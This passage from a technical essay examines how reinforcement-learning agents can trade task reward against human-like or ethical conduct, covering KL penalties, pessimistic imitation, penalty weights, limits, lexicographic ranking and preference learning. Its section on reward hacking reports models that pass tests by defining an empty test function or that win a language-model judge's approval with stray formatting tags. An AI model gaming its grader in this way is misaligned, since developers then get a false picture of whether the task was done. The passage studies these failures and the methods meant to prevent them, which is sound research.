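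The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern while incurring only a small distance penalty. But the theorem relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The silent teacher was also rude rather than dangerous.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed fix uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over all explanations. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

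Suppose two explanations of how people behave at the loading bay remain. In one, people always stop there, and in the other, they stop 70% of the time and reverse 30%. If the two have equal weight, an ordinary Bayesian imitator would reverse with probability 0.15. The pessimistic imitator stops with probability 0.7, never reverses, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. Any agent within a given KL distance of the imitator is then at least as close to people, and it can't take an action that people never take. An explanation stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. To keep the true explanation in the set with probability 1 − δ, the designer must set α below δ times that explanation's starting weight. A program that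 describes human behaviour is presumably very long, so its starting weight is tiny. The set would have to be enormous, so its explanations could often disagree and the imitator could often ask for help.

The known guarantee is that the cubes of the probabilities of those requests have a finite sum over infinite time. The probability of a request therefore falls towards zero, but the total number of requests may keep growing. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the guarantee, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and 20,000 times in its first hundred million, so someone would have to be available throughout.

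Nobody has built a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility. The repair also limits the agent to things people might do. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan stops working when someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another argued that a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it were unlike anything a person would try. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and claim only that the method could allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe.

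### Reward hacking under the penalty

The best recent measurements are of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The grader called a function named run_tests, which the model could define itself, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. The table shows results under the instructions used in training.

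| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward only | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Reward with a KL penalty under default instructions only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The KL penalty eliminated the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original model under all four sets of instructions that Zhao and colleagues tried. The last row shows their own method, which penalises changes in how the model answers without special instructions and so leaves the model freer to improve under the training instructions. The differences in accuracy are less certain than those in hacking, because accuracy after training on reward alone had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs. They give results for the ordinary KL penalty at only one weight, 0.05, so a lower weight might have kept more of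 the improvement.

The penalty probably worked by keeping the model from finding the loophole. A hack scored 3 points more than a wrong answer, which at a weight of 0.05 would offset the penalty for 60 nats of divergence. This figure is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but it suggests that hacking would have increased the net reward once the model found it. Training lasted 200 updates, and a longer run or a more capable model might find the loophole despite the penalty. That would match the trouble Cohen and colleagues had with a fixed weight.

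Hacking is also a much narrower category than unethical action. A model that writes an empty test cheats the developer, and a hacking rate of 0% does not show whether the same model would deceive a customer or help with a fraud. The penalty worked here because the original model never used the loophole.

### Training without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used a penalty of this kind, but several published recipes now omit it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without it on tasks that a program can grade, while Kimi was trained with it for stability. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also omits it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics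 questions, does so because the reference model would not fit in memory alongside the one in training. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for materials science, however, keeps the penalty, partly to prevent "exploitative outputs".

Developers who keep the penalty often do so more for stable training than for human-like conduct, but the evidence that it stabilises training is mixed. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on training. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made training collapse when rewards were rare, but that penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model itself, not from a human policy. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits average drift but not the occasional update that changes the model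 sharply.

Whether omitting the penalty is risky depends on the grader. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on school mathematics, grading answers with either an exact check or a language model. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training method | Exact check, smaller model | Exact check, larger model | Judge, smaller model | Judge, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
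| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and brought no benefit. With the judge, training without the penalty made the larger model far worse, and the penalty prevented this. Without a penalty, models learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and formatting tags.

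*Gradient regularisation*, the method in the last row, favours solutions where a small change to the model's parameters changes the reward only slightly. This is meant to work because reward hacks tend to sit on narrow peaks of the reward, while good answers earn steady rewards across a wider area. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour a broad area where the reward is wrong. They also tested *reference resets*, which regularly replace the reference with the current model. On a summarising task, this raised one model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. But each reset lets the policy move further from the starting model. In theory, the best policy after ten rounds is the same as the best policy under a single penalty with a tenth of the weight.

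Other replacements for the distance penalty correct the reward or punish the hack directly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained the reward model to give low scores to answers it might be overrating. With no distance penalty, using this model to pick the best of several summaries raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalises only tokens that the reward model's training data would not contain in that context. Its reward model picked the better of two answers 75.91% of the time when the answers stayed within that data, and 58.10% when they did not.

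*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested deducting a fixed amount of reward for each detected hack. Larger deductions cut hacking from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside the training data, and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing hacks from the fine-tuning examples kept the hacking rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Both methods preserved honest performance, but developers can use them only if they can already recognise the hack.

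## Choosing the weight between human conduct and task reward

A penalty weight of 0.05 stopped a small language model from gaming its tests, while the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus used 0.0001 for most of its own moves. The smaller weight was not necessarily the weaker penalty, because each penalty was weighed against a different reward.

### The scale problem

Suppose an agent maximises R − cV, where R is its total task reward, V is its number of ethical violations and c is the blending weight. If the designer doubles every task reward, the agent maximises

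2R − cV = 2 [R − (c/2) V]

Doubling the task rewards without changing the penalty has the same effect as halving the penalty, because multiplying a whole objective by 2 doesn't change which policy is best. At the queue, a penalty of 1.5 outweighs the one point that pushing saves. If the designer doubles the rewards to 20 for the delivery and −2 per step, pushing saves two points and the robot pushes again. Under a distance penalty, the same change raises the β at which the robot is indifferent from 0.218 to 0.435. HAVA avoids this problem because it multiplies the reward, but its recovery speed has to suit the number of steps between a breach and the next reward.

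In the Pac-Man study, Noothigattu and colleagues had to choose the scale of the learned reward themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning produced a penalty of 0.97 for eating a ghost, while the game awarded 200 points. They multiplied the learned reward by roughly 958, which raised the penalty to 930. Without that step, λ, the weight on the learned reward, would have needed to exceed about 0.995 for the penalty to outweigh the points for a ghost.

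In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) learn a separate action distribution for each objective and train one policy on a combination of them. The designer can then set priorities without comparing the objectives' units, but still has to decide what the priorities are.

Putting rewards on a common scale can also cancel a weight by accident. *RVPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, describes this problem for pass-or-fail criteria. If a criterion is worth 0.3 instead of 1, its scores vary 0.3 times as much, so dividing them by their spread cancels the 0.3. The designer has to apply the weight after the division.

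Even a correctly applied weight may have little effect if one objective is much easier to learn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for correct mathematical answers and for keeping them under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard test by at most 1.3 percentage points. They had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on that test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. To give conduct priority in the same way, a designer could reward the robot for a delivery only if it pushed nobody.

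### Why Pac-Man's behaviour flips

With λ as the weight on conduct, the blended reward for the step on which Pac-Man eats a ghost is

(1 − λ) × 200 − λ × 930

This is zero at λ = 200/(200 + 930), or about 0.18. Eating a ghost adds 8 points at λ = 0.17 and subtracts 3 at 0.18. The calculation is the same for every ghost, so as λ rises past this value the agent goes from eating as many as it can to eating almost none. If some ghosts were worth 100 points and others 400, the agent would stop eating the 100-point ghosts at about 0.10 and the 400-point ghosts at about 0.30. The film recommender changed more gradually, probably because its films differed in both predicted reward and acceptability.

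The observed flip came later, between 0.215 and 0.22. At 0.215 the agent still ate many ghosts, although the one-step calculation gives a loss of 43 points for each one. It behaved as if a ghost were worth about 260 points instead of 200.

The calculation leaves out the steps before and after the ghost is eaten, which matter because the orchestrator's payoff includes expected future returns. When the task policy moves towards a scared ghost, the expected game score rises because the 200 points are closer. The expected conduct return hardly falls, because it is calculated as if the constrained policy will take over and turn away. Moving towards the ghost therefore scores well on both sides until the last step, when the penalty arrives. This would push the weight at which the choice flips above 0.18.

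Other omissions could move it in either direction. An eaten ghost returns to the centre and becomes dangerous again, and winning counts for much less in the learned reward than in the game. The orchestrator also predicts all of this from the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues did not measure these effects separately, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

### A compromise that no weight selects

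Suppose a designer can choose between three policies for the delivery robot, which passes people who need help.

| Policy | Deliveries per day | People helped per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 100 | 0 |
| Stop on the ground floor only | 70 | 20 |
| Always stop | 40 | 50 |

A designer who wants at least 65 deliveries and at least 15 people helped must choose the middle policy. A weighted sum gives it a score of 70 + 20w, where w is the value of helping one person. This beats never stopping only if w is above 1.5 and always stopping only if w is below 1, so no weight gives the middle policy the highest score. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two measures of fairness, in which maximising a weighted sum can select only two of the three policies worth considering.

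One remedy is to measure how far each policy falls short of the best available result on each objective, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here the best results are 100 deliveries and 50 people helped. With equal weights, the policies' largest shortfalls are 50, 30 and 60, so the middle policy is best by this measure.

The problem disappears if the robot may choose its policy at random and only averages matter. If it never stops on three days out of five and always stops on the other two, it averages 76 deliveries and 20 people helped, which is better than the middle policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that, when policies may be random, any policy that no other beats on every objective maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. A designer may still reasonably object that this robot would help nobody on most days.

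### Sweeps and tolerances

The most common way to choose a weight is a sweep. The designer trains an agent at each of several weights, measures its task performance and violations, and plots one against the other. This requires many training runs and a way to count violations.

The sweep should reach a compliant policy if one exists, because *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves that some finite weight then makes every best policy obey the norms. In the queue example, if a push never saves more than five points, any penalty above 5 is enough. The theorem does not limit how much task reward is lost, and the curve does not show which point to choose, a choice Ghasemi and Crowley call "fundamentally underdetermined".

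A designer could instead base the limit on how much people differ from one another. Suppose recordings show that people push 1% of the time on average, and that the pushiest ordinary visitors do so 5% of the time. The KL divergence of such a visitor from the crowd is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

The designer then chooses the weight that keeps the robot within 0.041 of the human policy. At the queue, that weight is β ≈ 0.61, or about 1.21 if the task reward doubles. The tolerance doesn't change with the reward because it measures behaviour. But setting it requires repeated recordings of the same individuals, and it becomes looser wherever people behave worse. HAVA takes its range of speeds from drivers, but Varys and colleagues set the 1 km/h tolerance around that range by hand.

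### Limits with an adjustable penalty

A designer may find it easier to set a limit, such as five pushes a day, than a price for each push. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard method. The agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations, and the penalty grows whenever violations exceed the limit:

c ← max[0, c + η (violations − limit)]

Here η sets how fast the penalty changes. If the designer doubles the task reward, the penalty rises until the limit holds again.

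Suppose the robot meets 100 queues a day, η is 0.01 and the penalty starts at zero. The robot pushes through every queue on the first day, and the penalty rises to 0.95. Pushing still saves more than the penalty, so the robot does the same on the second day and the penalty rises to 1.90. The robot then stops pushing, and the penalty falls by 0.05 a day until it reaches 0.95 again. From then on, the robot pushes through all 100 queues on one day in every 20, which meets the limit on average but isn't what the designer intended.

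Real training is less extreme, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report the same oscillation and overshoot. Their remedy also adjusts the penalty according to how large the excess is and how fast it is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the oscillation gets worse when a neural network learns a separate penalty for each state.

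Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the all-or-nothing response with a smoother one. Their agents kept average violations within the limit in all six test settings, and in several they earned more reward and committed fewer violations than a human baseline. An adjustable penalty can still reduce task performance. In a simulated driving task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an adjustable penalty lowered the violation rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with a fixed penalty, but it also lowered the return.

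A limit above zero permits some harm. With a limit of five pushes, the best policy for the task pushes five times, in the queues where pushing saves the most time.

### Ranking ethics above the task

No weight is needed if the objectives are strictly ranked. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as maximising the first objective, then using the second only to choose among the policies that do so. With human conduct ranked first, the robot would walk round the queue, however many steps pushing through would save.

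Ranking ethical conduct above task reward works only if several policies tie on conduct, because reward is used only to choose among them. If conduct is measured by closeness to the human policy, only an exact copy of that policy scores best, so the agent copies human behaviour regardless of its task. A count of violations is a more suitable measure because many policies can have none. But when an agent estimates its risk of violations from experience, two estimates are almost never equal, so a meaningless difference of one in a million can decide the action.

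Designers can instead set an ethical threshold and accept any policy that meets it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier threshold methods were heuristics without guarantees, and that agents trained with them sometimes failed to reach the goal. Random outcomes cause further problems. In an example in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent discards an action that misses the threshold, takes the fastest one left, and ends up with a policy that is worse overall than another available policy.

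### Learning the weights by asking people

People who cannot assign a number to good conduct may still be able to say which of two attempts they prefer. MORAL, the method that Peschl and colleagues tested on the fire-extinguisher task, infers the weights from these preferences.

It first learns one reward function from each group of demonstrators. To put these on a similar scale, it divides each by the return of a policy trained to imitate that group. The designer can add a task reward as a further component. At first, all non-negative weight vectors with a length of at most 1 are equally plausible. The method then repeats three steps:

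1. Train the agent on the average of the plausible weights.
2. Show someone two of the agent's attempts and ask which is better.
3. Make the weights that predicted the answer more plausible.

For attempts i and j with reward totals r(i) and r(j), the weights w predict that the person will prefer i with probability

P(i over j) = exp[w · r(i)] / (exp[w · r(i)] + exp[w · r(j)])

Suppose a fast attempt scores 1.0 on the task and 0.2 on conduct, while a considerate one scores 0.6 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 on the task and 0.2 on conduct, the predicted chance that the person chooses the considerate attempt is 46%, and with the weights reversed it is 64%. If the two sets of weights were equally plausible beforehand and the person chooses the considerate attempt, the probability of the conduct-heavy set rises from 50% to 58%. If the reward totals were not rescaled, they could be so large that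 a single mistaken answer would rule out the correct weights.

MORAL also selects which pair of recent attempts to ask the person about, picking the pair that should rule out the most weights whichever way the person answers. Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, training on the combined learned rewards minimises a weighted average of KL divergences from the demonstrators' modelled behaviour. Learning the weights therefore means learning how strongly to penalise distance from the modelled behaviour of each group of demonstrators.

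The emergency task uses a 6 by 6 grid, and the agent has 75 steps. The simulated judge preferred the attempt that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 answers from the judge, the agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. Another method, which learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps there. That method had neither the task reward nor the demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning weights.

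The second, harder task gave the agent 50 steps on a 16 by 16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles without breaking vases. One group of demonstrators helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and with 25 answers most agents came close to it. Agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because breaking a vase did not affect the delivery reward.

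In another test, the judge always preferred the attempt that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because it could only combine rewards that came from demonstrators who avoided the vases. This protection fails if even one of the combined rewards does not penalise the harm, as was the case with the delivery reward.

All of these answers came from fixed rules. When Peschl and colleagues made 10% of the answers random, the error rose sharply. But even with 30% random answers, the chosen questions gave slightly better results than randomly selected questions with perfect answers.

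*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) handles disagreement between people by grouping those with similar priorities and learning one set of weights for each group. In a firefighting task, 15 simulated people weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The method reproduced 96.8% of their preferences, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. It usually found four sets of priorities, although there were five.

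*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses comparisons made under stated weights and trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them later. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward from each teacher but does not learn how much each teacher should count. It returns a set of policies for people to choose from.

### When good conduct is cheap

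The task cost depends on the alternatives as well as the weight. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points and each step loses 1.

| Situation | Ignoring others | Acting well | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route round the queue takes 22 steps instead of 20 | 80 | 78 | 2 (2.5%) |
| Helping someone who has collapsed adds 30 steps | 80 | 50 | 30 (37.5%) |

In the first case, any penalty above 2 makes the robot walk round. Raising the penalty to 1,000 has no further effect on its task score, because a robot that walks round never incurs it, so the designer needs only a rough weight. A large weight on the whole human policy, however, could also make the robot stop and browse.

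In the second case, the robot helps only if the bonus is above 30, and helping takes 30 steps whatever the bonus. If the parcel were worthless after 40 steps, helping would reduce the robot's task reward by 130, to −50. No choice of weight can avoid this, because helping uses time that the task needs. Similarly, sparing the ghosts lowers Pac-Man's highest possible score by 800 points under any method.

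### Whether ethics can be one number

Ghasemi and Crowley object that a single reward hides trade-offs, and their objection applies to any method that adds conduct and task reward. A robot with a score of 6 may have walked round the queue, or pushed through and taken a small penalty, and the score doesn't show which. Rescaling one moral consideration can also change which policy scores highest. Ghasemi and Crowley would keep a separate reward for each value, set minimum levels for some, and report the trade-offs openly. They would apply a filter for non-negotiable rules before any weighing.

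The obvious reply is that an agent has to act, and each action settles the trade-off in that situation. If a robot walks round someone when pushing saves one point but pushes when it saves five, it acts as if avoiding a push were worth between one and five points, even if nobody specified that value. This reply draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number.

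One can reject one of those conditions, continuity. Suppose a robot prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to killing a bystander. Continuity requires the robot to accept some small enough chance of killing the bystander in exchange for the faster delivery. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies agents that refuse every such gamble. It proves that no single number can represent these preferences, but two ranked numbers can, the first being the probability of safety.

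Such an agent still makes an extreme trade-off, because it would accept any delay to reduce the risk of a death from two in a billion to one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues say that a ranking suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice. They add that a single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it does not change. In the queue example, a large enough penalty produces the same behaviour as a ranking.

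The reply therefore shows that a designer cannot avoid trade-offs by refusing to name a weight, but not that the resulting weight is justified or that a single total adequately records what the agent did. Even if the agent learns from a single reward, a designer can record task reward and each kind of violation separately, and show the trade-off to the people affected before anyone sets the weight.
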